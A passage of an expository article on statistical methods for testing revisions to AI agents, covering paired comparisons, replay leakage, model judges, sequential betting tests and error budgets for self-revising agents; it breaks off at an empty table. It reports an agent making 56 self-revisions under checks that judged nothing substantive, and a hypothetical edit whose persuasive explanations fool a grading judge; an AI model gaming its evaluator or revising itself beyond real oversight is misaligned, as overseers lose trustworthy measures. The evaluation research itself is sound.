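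Another approach uses a second model to grade every case and a small number of human grades to correct that model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model. Partway through, the researchers began adding questions too hard for the model. The second model's grades shortened the average time to an alarm. The refund company could do something similar for disputes still awaiting a final result.

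### When to discard old outcomes

After a real change, the old outcomes describe an agent or a market that no longer exists. It's tempting to throw them all away, but a biased estimate from many cases can be more accurate than an unbiased one from a few. Suppose the company has m outcomes from before a change and n from after it, and the change shifted the true rate by b. Averaging all of them gives a smaller expected squared error than using only the new ones when

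b < √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)).

The right side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new rates. With 100 old outcomes and 20 new ones, it's 12 points, so the company should keep the old outcomes unless it believes the change moved the rate by more than that. Once it has 100 new outcomes, the limit falls to 7 points.

Switching to a new model could easily move the rate by 12 points, but rewording a prompt rarely will. A change may also affect only some cases. If a courier's tracking system fails, for example, the old outcomes for disputes that don't involve a courier are still as informative as before.

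The company should choose the cutoff date from the list of changes, not from the results, and discard all outcomes before that date, both good and bad.

A chart's baseline can also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn or drift. But a baseline that includes every new outcome can hide a slow decline, because it falls along with the agent's performance. If the company makes a major revision every month and starts a new chart each time, every chart will have only one point, so frequent revision makes problems harder to notice.

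### Fifty-six revisions in five weeks

AllPath, which trades with simulated money at live market prices, shows how often an agent may revise itself when nothing makes it wait. For the first two and a half weeks, a human operator, Zhang, had to approve each change the agent proposed in its nightly review. Zhang rejected two of the six. In both, the agent proposed buying near the current price because the market had risen above its planned purchase prices. Zhang thought the rise was part of a cycle and preferred to wait.

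For the next five weeks, the agent's changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in code. It made 56 changes, about two per trading day. The checks rejected none, but they covered only things like whether the agent had edited the latest version of a file, not whether a change was a good idea. Of nine changes to the prices at which the agent would sell to limit a loss, four moved the price closer to the market price and five moved it farther away.

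Moving the sale price to follow the market may be reasonable because market prices wander, as Macgregor's objection suggests, even though it looks like the funnel's rule 4. The agent also recognized ordinary variation in at least one case. Its orders sometimes went through at prices about 1% on the wrong side of their triggers because human approval took 20 to 120 minutes, and it wrote itself a note not to treat this as a flaw in the rule.

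During those five weeks the agent also added 19 new rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, at a median of eight days after they were added. An operator can remove a sound rule while reorganizing a strategy, or because the market has moved and the rule no longer applies, so the removals don't prove that most of the new rules were responses to noise. Zhang and Li don't treat removal as proof that a rule was wrong. Four of the removals concerned one idea, an exit rule for options that the agent added to four strategies on the same day and the operator removed from all four eight days later, so the 11 removals weren't all separate judgments. The operator was also the paper's first author, and a different person might have kept more or fewer of the rules.

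The fact that the other rules survived doesn't show that they were good, either. Zhang and Li don't report the account's return, because seven and a half weeks of trading couldn't show whether the strategies worked. To find out whether the removed rules were noise, someone would have to compare what each strategy earned with and without the rule. If a rule never triggered before the operator removed it, the two results would be the same.

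## Getting more evidence from the same outcomes

The refund company can't make its disputes resolve faster, but it can often learn more from each one. Running the incumbent and the candidate on the same cases usually helps most. Other methods measure each outcome more finely or use cases whose true outcome is still unknown. Most of these methods can introduce errors that more data won't remove.

### How much pairing saves

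Score each case +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, and 0 if both do equally well. The average score is the measured difference between the versions. If d is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the true difference, the variance of that average over n cases is

(d − δ²)/n.

For the refund agent, the unpaired variance is 0.48/n with n cases for each version, so pairing helps most when the versions seldom disagree. The number of cases needed for 80% power is

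n = 2.8² × (d − δ²)/δ².

For a rise from 60% to 70%, the unpaired comparison took about 350 cases per version, or 700 in all.

| Share of discordant pairs | Cases needed, each run under both versions |
|---|---|
| 46% | about 350 |
| 30% | about 230 |
| 20% | about 150 |
| 15% | about 110 |

The top row shows what to expect if one version's success on a case doesn't help predict the other's. Even then, pairing halves the total number of cases because each case tests both versions. The share can't be lower than 10%, the size of the improvement. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the same two limits for comparing medical tests.

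Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired formula typically required less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula requires for each model (a median factor of 2.15). Kotawala also warns that taking the unpaired figure from a standard calculator and multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation can give too few pairs. To compare success rates of 65% and 60% when the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, a developer needs 1,028 pairs, but this method gives 515 with several standard calculators.

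Two versions of one agent should agree more often than two different models, but randomness in the agent makes them disagree on some cases even when an edit does nothing. Running each version several times per case and averaging the results reduces this noise. Suppose the variance of a single paired difference is 0.24, of which 0.16 comes from variation between runs. With four runs of each version, the variance from runs falls to 0.04 and the total to 0.12, so the company needs about 95 cases instead of 190.

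*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 164 coding questions. The difference between their scores must reach 11 points to be significant if the comparison is unpaired, 8 points if it is paired, and 2 to 4 points if it is paired and uses scores averaged over several runs. Each additional run helps less, though. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per case cut the variance of one version's score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but extra runs can't remove the third of the original variance that comes from differences between cases.

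Pairing can't make a tiny effect detectable in a small sample. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which video frames to show a model. On 900 questions, no method was significantly better than choosing evenly spaced frames. The measured effect had the opposite sign from the full result in 35.8% of random 200-question subsets.

### Replaying past cases

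A replay runs the candidate on recorded past cases. It can produce a hundred paired comparisons in an afternoon, but only if the developer can tell how the candidate's decisions would have turned out. That is easy for a forecasting agent, because the forecast doesn't affect the event. For a small trade, the recorded prices give a good approximation of the result.

The refund agent is harder to replay. If the incumbent offered $40 and the customer appealed, the record doesn't show whether the customer would have accepted $60. The company knows the candidate's outcome only when it makes the same decision as the incumbent, and those cases can't show a difference between the two agents. When the two decisions differ, staff could judge from the documents which was right, but that wouldn't measure how the customer would respond.

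A replay also fails if the agent already has information about the outcome. This can happen in several ways:

- The model may have learned the result in training.
- A search tool may return articles written after the event.
- The case file may contain later notes, such as "customer appealed".
- The agent's stored lessons may come from the very cases in the replay.

Pairing doesn't cancel this leakage if the candidate has more of it. Suppose the incumbent's model was trained on data up to January and the candidate's on data up to June. On questions that resolved in March, the candidate may win because its training data included the answers. The developer should use cases that resolved after both models' training data ends, restrict every tool to what was available on the original date, and restore the agent's memory to its state on that date. Prompting the model for the outcome without any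 case documents is a useful extra check, although a wrong answer doesn't rule out leakage.

### Two trading fleets and their retractions

Live trading can produce a lot of data without showing which version of an agent is better. An example is the record Barton and colleagues published in September 2026, which covers two fleets of agents. In one, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The other had 500 to 599 agents over its first ten weeks, mostly trading crypto derivatives with simulated money at live prices.

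Treating positions opened on the same day as independent made the researchers' intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. By that measure, 6,400 closed positions contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones (6,400/2.5²). When they calculated uncertainty by day, none of the second fleet's 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates or 9 cohorts was reliably profitable.

Barton and colleagues retracted three earlier findings. One was an apparent advantage that came from a timestamp error. The other two each claimed that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one, and the researchers abandoned both within an hour of checking which days each group had traded on. A developer who releases a candidate on a Monday and compares its results with the incumbent's from the previous week could make the same mistake.

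They drew 17 rules from such failures. One is to compare identical copies of an agent before comparing different versions. Their copies with identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart, so they treat any smaller difference as noise. In one case, moving an unchanged agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. Other rules require holding out whole periods instead of random trades, applying the same fee to every version, and calculating profits from trade records, not the agents' own reports.

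The researchers also replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three leading models. They measured how far each model's choice fell short of the best achievable result, and the three averages ranged only from 2.6327% to 2.6437%. No difference was close to significant. The situations came from just seven days, so the replay could have missed a modest difference, but it gave no reason to pay for the most expensive model, which cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for one of the others. Barton and colleagues don't use replays as evidence of live profit, because a replay holds everything except the agent's choice fixed.

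Replay was more informative about a mechanical change, a fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The researchers compared what each position earned with what it would have earned under the rule. The rule added 0.39 percentage points per position, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.57. The two results for each position shared the same entry and later prices, which removed much of the noise. Still, none of the 16 exit rules they tested made the fleet profitable.

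### One past and nine possible futures

Even a perfect replay tests an agent on only one history. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ranking from that history would hold in other conditions. It ranked four combinations, two kinds of trading agent with two models each, by replaying their learned strategies on market data from 2020 to 2026. It then ran all four through nine simulated futures running to the end of 2035, including an energy crisis, a debt crisis and a pandemic. During the simulations, the agents kept learning and saw only data up to the current simulated date.

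The historical winner came first in only one of the nine futures. The median correlation between the historical ranking and the later ones was −0.80, close to a complete reversal. Splitting the money equally among 15 assets and rebalancing every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 agent runs, so most of the agents' profits weren't evidence of skill either.

These results suggest a risk but don't measure it reliably. With only four agents, a random ordering has a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six, and each agent ran only once per future. AI agents also wrote the scenarios, which aren't forecasts, and the method for generating prices may have favored regular rebalancing. The historical ranking was unusually weak evidence too, because it used the same years the agents had learned from. Still, a developer who picks a trading agent based on one good year should check whether it also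 did well in the different kinds of market within that year.

### Shadow runs and random assignment

A shadow run gives the candidate current cases but doesn't let it act. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so they can't leak, and both versions face the same conditions. This is close to ideal for a forecasting agent, since the developer can record both forecasts and score them when the question resolves. It requires a second set of model calls, and the developer still has to wait for the outcomes.

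When an agent's actions change the outcome, a shadow run misses that effect, just as a replay does. The simulated accounts that Barton and colleagues studied paid no funding charges and always traded at the displayed price, as if their own orders never moved it. They also closed failing leveraged positions about half as promptly as the real exchange would have. A candidate in a shadow run can therefore look better than it would with real money.

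Random assignment lets both versions act, each on its own share of the live cases. AWS's *A/B testing* guide describes a service that does this for deployed agents. It keeps each user session with one version and scores the sessions automatically. The refund company could also use random assignment, but it should assign whole shipments, since disputes from the same shipment aren't independent.

This comparison is unpaired, so it doesn't reduce the number of outcomes needed. With ten disputes a month for each version, the standard error after two months is still about 15 points. But a new courier or a holiday rush now affects both versions, whereas in a comparison of March with April it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the revision. Customers suffer if the candidate is worse, so the company should replay old cases first to catch obvious faults.

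### Finer scores and fairer comparisons

Counting only wins and losses discards information. Suppose the incumbent forecasting agent gives a probability of 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, and the candidate gives them 80%. If a forecast counts as right whenever it is on the correct side of 50%, both agents get the same questions right, so their accuracy will be identical however many questions they answer. The candidate's Brier score, however, is better by an average of 0.04 per question, the square of the incumbent's 20-point error. The per-question difference has a standard deviation of 0.16, so about 125 independent questions are enough to detect it with 80% power. Detecting a 10-point error would take about 500.

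Graded scores can help with other work too. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that three agents produced acceptable work 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% of the time, but a paired test on 70 shared tasks found no significant difference in acceptance. The agents' scores on a graded quality scale differed more, relative to the noise. A finer score isn't always less noisy, though. Trading profits, for example, can be very noisy because they are heavy-tailed.

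Developers can also adjust for difficulty. Suppose the refund agent wins 80% of disputes with a photograph and 40% of those without one. If 14 of 20 disputes have a photograph in March but only 6 of 20 do in April, the expected success rate falls from 68% to 52% even if the agent hasn't changed. Comparing each dispute with the usual rate for its type removes this difference, but in a month with equal numbers of each type, it reduces the variance by only 17%.

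The company must define difficulty by facts available before the agent acted, and estimate the usual rates from earlier cases. If it calls a dispute hard because the agent lost it, the adjustment will hide the agent's mistakes. Wang also found that the difficulty of individual questions is hard to estimate when answers are highly random, so it is safer to estimate difficulty for a few broad types of case than for each case separately.

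### When a stand-in misleads

A stand-in is a measure that arrives sooner or costs less than the true outcome, such as a customer rating or a model's grade of the transcript. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested stand-ins on 25 agent configurations that served simulated customers. A model judge's ranking of the 25 closely matched their ranking by actual success rate (a correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, as a candidate's and its incumbent's usually are, the judge rated the worse agent higher 31% of the time.

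Customer satisfaction did not help identify failures. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that human raters found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations they rated. The judge did better because it could see the customer's goal and what the agent did with its tools. The agent had failed in 20% of the conversations the judge accepted, compared with 40.2% overall. A judge that read the conversation without that information did worse, with failures in 32.7% of the conversations it accepted.

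A stand-in is most dangerous when a revision changes how it relates to the true outcome. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share of cases a judge will pass as

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where θ is the true success rate, q₁ is the share of real successes the judge recognizes, and q₀ is the share of real failures it recognizes. Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 80%. The judge then passes 62% of the refund agent's cases when the true rate is 60%. Now suppose a useless edit makes the agent's explanations more persuasive, so the judge recognizes only 60% of failures. It passes 70% of cases, and the edit appears to gain 8 points.

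Solving the formula for θ is meant to correct the judge's errors, but with the old values of q₁ and q₀ it makes this comparison worse. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 71%, an apparent gain of 11 points. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, applying the same corrections to two models even reversed the sign of the difference between them. The company therefore needs some true outcomes from each version to check its judge.

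### Combining judged cases with true outcomes

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a judge's grades on many cases and corrects them with a few true outcomes. Suppose a larger company's agent settles 220 disputes a month, and staff establish the true result of a random 20. The judge passes 62% of the other 200. Among the 20 that staff checked, it passes 13, but only 12 were real successes. The estimate is the judge's average plus the average correction:

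0.62 + (12 − 13)/20 = 0.57.

With the judge described above, which recognizes 90% of successes and 80% of failures, this estimate has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 11 for the 20 true outcomes alone. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its grades are less reliable. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), this version reduces the number of true outcomes needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the judge's grades explain. R² is about 0.5 here, so with 200 judged cases, the 20 true outcomes give about as much precision as 37 would alone.

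That calculation assumes the company knows how much weight to give the judge. But the company has to estimate the weight from the same 20 outcomes, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in this estimate can make the result worse than ignoring the judge. For normally distributed data and n true outcomes, the judge's correlation with the truth must exceed 1/√(n − 2) to help. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 outcomes, and the judge in this example exceeds it with a correlation of about 0.7.

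Comparing two versions on the same cases is harder. The relevant correlation is then between the difference in grades and the difference in outcomes. Chen and colleagues note that this can be very different from the correlation for either version alone. A judge that reliably identifies hopeless cases may still be poor at telling which of two similar answers is better.

The 20 true outcomes must also be a random sample. If easy disputes close sooner and the company uses the first 20 to close, its correction to the judge will be based on too many easy cases.

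### Outcomes that a gate hides

A gate creates a similar bias because the cases it blocks have no outcomes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects stand-ins, since a judge tested only on disputes that the refund agent settles may be wrong about those the agent passes to staff.

Other choices besides gates can hide outcomes in the same way. Barton and colleagues found that counting only closed trades left out half of all positions. If a revised agent sells its winners quickly and holds its losers, its closed trades will look better even if the account does no better.

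One remedy is to log what the agent would have done. In Luo and colleagues' trading simulations, a gate blocked any portfolio change whose forecast gain didn't exceed its trading cost. The system saved each blocked proposal and its forecasts, so a researcher can use later prices to estimate what the proposal would have earned. For an agent that handles refunds, a log can show the offer it would have made, but not how the customer would have responded.

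The other remedy is to let a small random share of blocked cases through. Suppose the gate blocks ten disputes a month and the company releases one in five at random. After a year it has 24 outcomes, enough to estimate the agent's success rate on blocked disputes with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To estimate how the agent would do without the gate, the company counts each released dispute five times, because it represents itself and four others that stayed blocked. Releasing cases this way is reasonable for small refunds that staff can correct later, but the company should test a gate that prevents payments to the wrong person only on recorded cases, with payments switched off.

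## Testing a revision while outcomes arrive

Testing a revision may take the refund company half a year, even when both versions can run on the same cases, and its developer will want to see results sooner. Looking early does no harm by itself, but running an ordinary significance test after each batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive. A *sequential test* lets the developer stop early while keeping that chance at a chosen level.

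### Why repeated looks create false positives

Suppose the candidate is no better or worse than the incumbent, and the company compares them every month using all the outcomes so far. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often such repeated comparisons eventually reach significance at the 5% level. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives these rates for evenly spaced comparisons.

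| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on separate data would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate here is 14% because each look reuses the earlier outcomes, so the results tend to agree. The rate rises with each further look, and a developer who never stops looking is certain to find a significant difference eventually. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a rate of 26.1% for a website experiment tested after every observation.

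Cancer researchers had the same problem in the 1970s. Pocock surveyed 40 trials, which typically enrolled about 33 patients a year. In 33 of the trials, investigators had already analyzed results partway through. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Wald's test of 60% against 75%

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control, to compare two specific rates. Suppose the refund company knows that the incumbent wins 60% of cases and wants to know whether the candidate wins 75%. Like the CUSUM chart, the test keeps a running total, but its total can fall below zero. Each outcome adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability at 75% to its probability at 60%, so a success adds log(0.75/0.60) = 0.223 and a failure adds log(0.25/0.40) = −0.470.

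The company chooses α, the chance of accepting a candidate whose true rate is 60%, and β, the chance of rejecting one whose true rate is 75%. It accepts the candidate when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α) and rejects it when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)). With α = 5% and β = 20%, these boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. The company would then accept a candidate that wins its first 13 cases and reject one that loses its first 4. A candidate that has lost 5 cases needs 23 wins to be accepted.

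The average number of cases is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per case. If the candidate's true rate is 60%, the total falls by an average of 0.054 per case and the final total averages −1.34 (5% of 2.77 plus 95% of −1.56), so the test takes about 25 cases. If the true rate is 75%, it takes about 38. Both figures are slightly higher in practice because the total usually goes past a boundary instead of landing on it. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 61 cases, or three months instead of one or two.

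This is a large saving, but the test is only valid if the incumbent would still win 60% of disputes. If this month's disputes are easier than usual and the incumbent would have won 70% of them, a candidate that is no better will tend to look like an improvement.

### Planned looks

A *group-sequential* test allows a fixed number of looks at the data and requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. Pocock's rule uses the same significance level at every look, stricter than the usual 5%. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts with an extremely strict level and ends close to 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the levels for five looks.

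| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.28% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.17% |

Suppose the refund company assigns cases to the two versions at random until each has 350 outcomes, and checks the results after every 70 outcomes per version. At the first check, Pocock's rule requires a measured difference of 20 points, and the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires 38. At the last check, they require 8.9 and 7.5 points, compared with 7.3 for an ordinary test.

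In Pocock's example, researchers compared two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, they found a difference that was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. A developer who expects up to ten looks can use Pocock's recommended level of 1%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with a nearly identical figure, 1.07%, four years earlier.

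By the textbook chapter's calculations for a test with three looks and 90% power, Pocock's rule can need up to 15% more cases than a single test, but it needs 28% fewer on average if the expected effect is real. The O'Brien-Fleming rule needs at most 2% more cases, and 20% fewer on average if the effect is real. These savings would shorten the company's almost three-year test of a ten-point gain by several months, but it would still be too slow to be much use.

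The company doesn't have to fix the number of looks in advance if it uses a *spending function*, which sets how much of the 5% error rate it may use by each point in the test. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) gives Lan and DeMets's spending functions that imitate Pocock's rule and the O'Brien-Fleming rule. Halfway through the planned outcomes, the company may have used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points under the Pocock version, but only about 0.6 under the O'Brien-Fleming version. The company can change its schedule during the test, as long as the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results.

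Late outcomes complicate any such schedule. If the company counts disputes as they close, and easy ones close sooner, a new version will look too good at first. Pocock's solution is to assess every patient after the same period, such as three months. The company could likewise score each dispute 60 days after it opens.

Stopping early also inflates the estimated gain. In the textbook chapter's simulation of ten looks under Pocock's rule, the true effect was 0.35, but the estimates from trials that reached significance averaged 0.53.

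### A betting test on discordant pairs

A third kind of test, which statisticians call *anytime-valid*, needs no schedule. The developer can check the results after every case, stop at any time for any reason, and resume later. The simplest of these tests work like a series of bets.

Suppose both versions handle the same cases. The company starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on the candidate at each discordant pair. It stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth at even odds, so its wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if the candidate wins the pair and by 1 − λ if the candidate loses. Cases on which the versions do equally well change nothing. After W wins and L losses, the wealth is

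(1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L.

The company accepts the candidate when its wealth reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the settings ZayxShawn used, wealth grows by 50% after a win, falls by 50% after a loss, and has to reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1, and eight bring it to 25.6. With one loss, nine wins bring it to 19.2, and ten bring it to 28.8.

| Losses | Wins needed, one exact test at the end | Wins needed, betting test |
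|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |

The freedom to look at any time therefore costs two or three extra wins.

The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*, and the proof is short. Suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so its chance q of winning the next discordant pair is at most one-half, whatever happened earlier. If the current wealth is M, the average wealth after the next bet is

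M × [q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = M × [1 + λ(2q − 1)] ≤ M.

No bet is favorable, so the company can't expect to make money by choosing when to stop. Suppose it stops when its wealth reaches 1/α or after n pairs, whichever comes first. Its average final wealth is then at most 1. Wealth is never negative, and every run that reached 1/α ends with at least that amount, so

1 ≥ average final wealth ≥ (1/α) × P(wealth reaches 1/α within n pairs).

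Multiplying by α shows that the probability is at most α. This is true for every n, so the chance of *ever* accepting a useless candidate is at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs or how often the developer looks. This kind of wealth is an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

The proof requires several things of the company:

- It must finish the candidate before the first test case. An edit partway through starts a new test with wealth of 1.
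- It must use new cases, not the ones that suggested the revision.
- It must choose each λ before seeing the outcome it applies to.
- It must not bet separately on correlated cases, such as disputes over the same shipment.

The company can make one bet per shipment. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a form of the test for any difference X between −1 and 1, in which each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX. Here X would be the candidate's success rate on the shipment's disputes minus the incumbent's.

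### Power and the size of the bet

Suppose the candidate is truly ten points better and the versions disagree on 15% of cases, so the candidate wins five of every six disagreements. If the company stops after 110 cases, the betting test accepts the candidate about 70% of the time, while a single exact test after 110 cases would accept it about 85% of the time. But the betting test can accept the candidate early, after about 53 cases in the 23% of runs where the candidate wins the first eight disagreements. If the company keeps going until it accepts the candidate, the betting test takes about 96 cases on average.

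The best λ for a candidate that wins a share q of discordant pairs is 2q − 1, so a bet of 0.5 is best for a candidate that wins 75% of them. With that bet, wealth shrinks in the long run if a better candidate wins only between 50% and about 63% of them, because each loss halves wealth while each win raises it by only 50%. For a five-point gain with the same 15% disagreement, λ = 0.5 takes about 510 cases and λ = 1/3 takes about 350.

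Since nobody knows q beforehand, the company can divide its starting wealth among several bet sizes and add up the results. Wu and colleagues did this with four equal parts and bets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The proof still applies, because a combination of unfavorable games is also unfavorable. It would no longer apply if the company ran all four and then reported only the most successful.

The same method can produce a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has a 95% probability of containing the true value in all of its intervals at once, so the developer can read the latest one at any time. The developer builds it by running a betting test against every possible value and keeping the values the test hasn't rejected. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, and with 100 outcomes a standard version extends about 15 percentage points to either side of a success rate, compared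 with about 10 for an ordinary interval.

### Outcomes without pairs

Only one version can handle each refund dispute, so the company can bet on pairs of disputes instead. It flips a coin to decide which version handles which dispute in each pair. X is 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. If the versions are equally good, the coin flip makes X zero on average, even if this month's disputes are harder than last month's.

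These pairs are much noisier than true pairs. Betting lets the developer stop at any time, but it doesn't remove that noise. If the candidate wins 70% of its disputes and the incumbent 60%, the candidate comes out ahead in 28% of pairs and behind in 18%. With λ = 0.5, wealth would shrink despite the ten-point gain. With λ = 0.2, wealth would take about 275 pairs to reach 20. That is 550 disputes, or more than two years of cases.

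If the incumbent's success rate is well established and conditions are stable, the company can give every dispute to the candidate and turn Wald's test into a betting test. The test starts with a wealth of 1, which is multiplied by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 after each success and by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 after each failure. If the candidate's true rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. Wealth takes about 60 disputes to reach 20 if the candidate's true rate is 75%, and about 200 if it is 70%.

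### Stopping for harm or futility

A test needs rules for dropping a candidate as well as for accepting one. To detect a harmful candidate, the company can keep a second wealth total for bets on the incumbent. Wrongly dropping an edit usually does less damage than leaving a harmful one running, so the threshold for dropping can be lower than the one for accepting, such as 5. At that threshold, the chance of dropping a candidate that is at least as good as the incumbent is at most 20%. With λ = 0.5, four straight losses by the candidate are enough to reach it.

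This protection is slow when the outcomes aren't truly paired. If the candidate lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, the harm total takes about 90 disputes, or more than four months, to reach 5. The company shouldn't rely on this protection for severe failures, such as a payment to the wrong person, which justify stopping after one case.

*Futility* means the candidate has little chance of being accepted before the test ends. Suppose the company allows 120 true pairs, and after 60 the candidate has 4 wins and 5 losses. Its wealth is 0.16, so it would need 12 straight wins to be accepted, but the remaining cases will probably produce only about nine discordant pairs. The company should stop and use those cases to test another idea. Stopping for futility can't raise the false positive rate of a betting test, because the guarantee holds for every stopping rule. It does lower the power slightly,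 since a few good candidates would have recovered from a bad start.

Checking results often can also change how people behave. Pocock warned that interim results can influence the investigators who see them, and advised keeping some of those results secret. If a developer starts excusing the candidate's failures after a promising month, the test is no longer fair. One solution is to have a program report only whether the candidate has reached a limit.

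### Choosing which cases to label

Some companies have thousands of cases but can have people check only a few. For this situation, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, developed a betting test for deciding whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a set tolerance. A model judge estimates how each version did on every case, and these estimates determine which case a person labels next. Cases on which both versions give the same answer need no label. Either of two false rejections can produce a wrong verdict, so each bet has to reach 2/α instead of 1/α, which is 40 instead of 20 when α = 0.05.

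They simulated updates with 3,000 questions and a tolerance of five points. When the versions gave the same answer to 85% of the questions, the test needed 23 to 159 labels on average, depending on the judge's accuracy and the size of the change. When every answer could differ, it needed 128 to 1,535. Labeling at random without the judge took about 2.5 times as many.

The common label-saving strategy of concentrating on cases where the judge is unsure took 6.5 times as many labels as the new test in these simulations. If a test rarely checks cases where the judge is confident, each label from those cases has to count for many unchecked ones. A single confident mistake by the judge could then wipe out the test's wealth, so every bet has to stay small.

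Other researchers use earlier answers to choose the next question. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this while updating an e-value after each answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values so that auditors can pursue suspected weaknesses and stop whenever they like. The refund company has less to gain from these methods because it can't choose which customers bring disputes.

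### Error budgets for many revisions

A 5% limit on each test doesn't limit the errors over a year. If the company tests 12 useless revisions, it should expect up to 0.6 false acceptances, and the chance of at least one is up to 46% if the tests are independent. If it tests 200 useless revisions, it could accept ten.

One solution is to set an *error budget* for the whole series. Wu and colleagues give the rule

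α_k = δ/(k(k + 1))

for the k-th test, where δ is the total budget. The levels never add up to more than δ, so the chance of ever accepting a useless revision is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. For the betting test with λ = 0.5, the tenth revision would need 19 straight wins.

The later tests therefore have little power. In Wu and colleagues' calculations for a modest improvement and at most 512 observations, a test at the 5% level accepts the improvement 28.7% of the time. At the stricter level used for the tenth test, it accepts the improvement only 4.6% of the time, and even the best possible test would do so only 14.6% of the time. They also prove that if each test can provide only limited evidence, a program with a fixed budget will eventually stop accepting anything.

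The simulations covered four settings, each with 2,000 series of 40 proposals. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of the series included at least one accepted change that was useless or harmful, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test used the 5% level. But the budget led to worse final performance and required more observations in all four settings. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, so it sacrificed real gains mainly to avoid harmless edits.

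*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a shrinking budget to an agent that edits its own step limit and strategy guidance. The method runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and adjusts the result because an edit can change the conditions under which the agent is judged. The paper does not prove that the combined system is safe.

### Controlling the share of bad acceptances

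A less strict goal is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted revisions that don't help. A team that accepts 20 revisions may tolerate one or two useless ones. In *alpha-investing*, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, each test uses up some of the error budget and each acceptance adds some back, so a team that finds real improvements can keep testing.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a related rule for agents that revise their own scaffolds. If B is the remaining budget, ρ the fraction to spend on this round and R the number of revisions accepted so far, the test's level is

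α = ρ × B × (R + 1),

up to a maximum, and the round uses up ρ × B of the budget. They set a total budget of 30% for 30 rounds. With equal spending, each round costs 1%, so the level is 1% before any acceptance and 5% after four. A language model can shift spending toward candidates that look promising, and poor choices by that model don't affect the guarantee.

They compared this rule with others on two reading tasks and one programming task, using two models, with five runs for each combination of task and model. The table averages the results over the six combinations, with final scores measured on 300 separate examples.

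| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted revisions that didn't help | Helpful revisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
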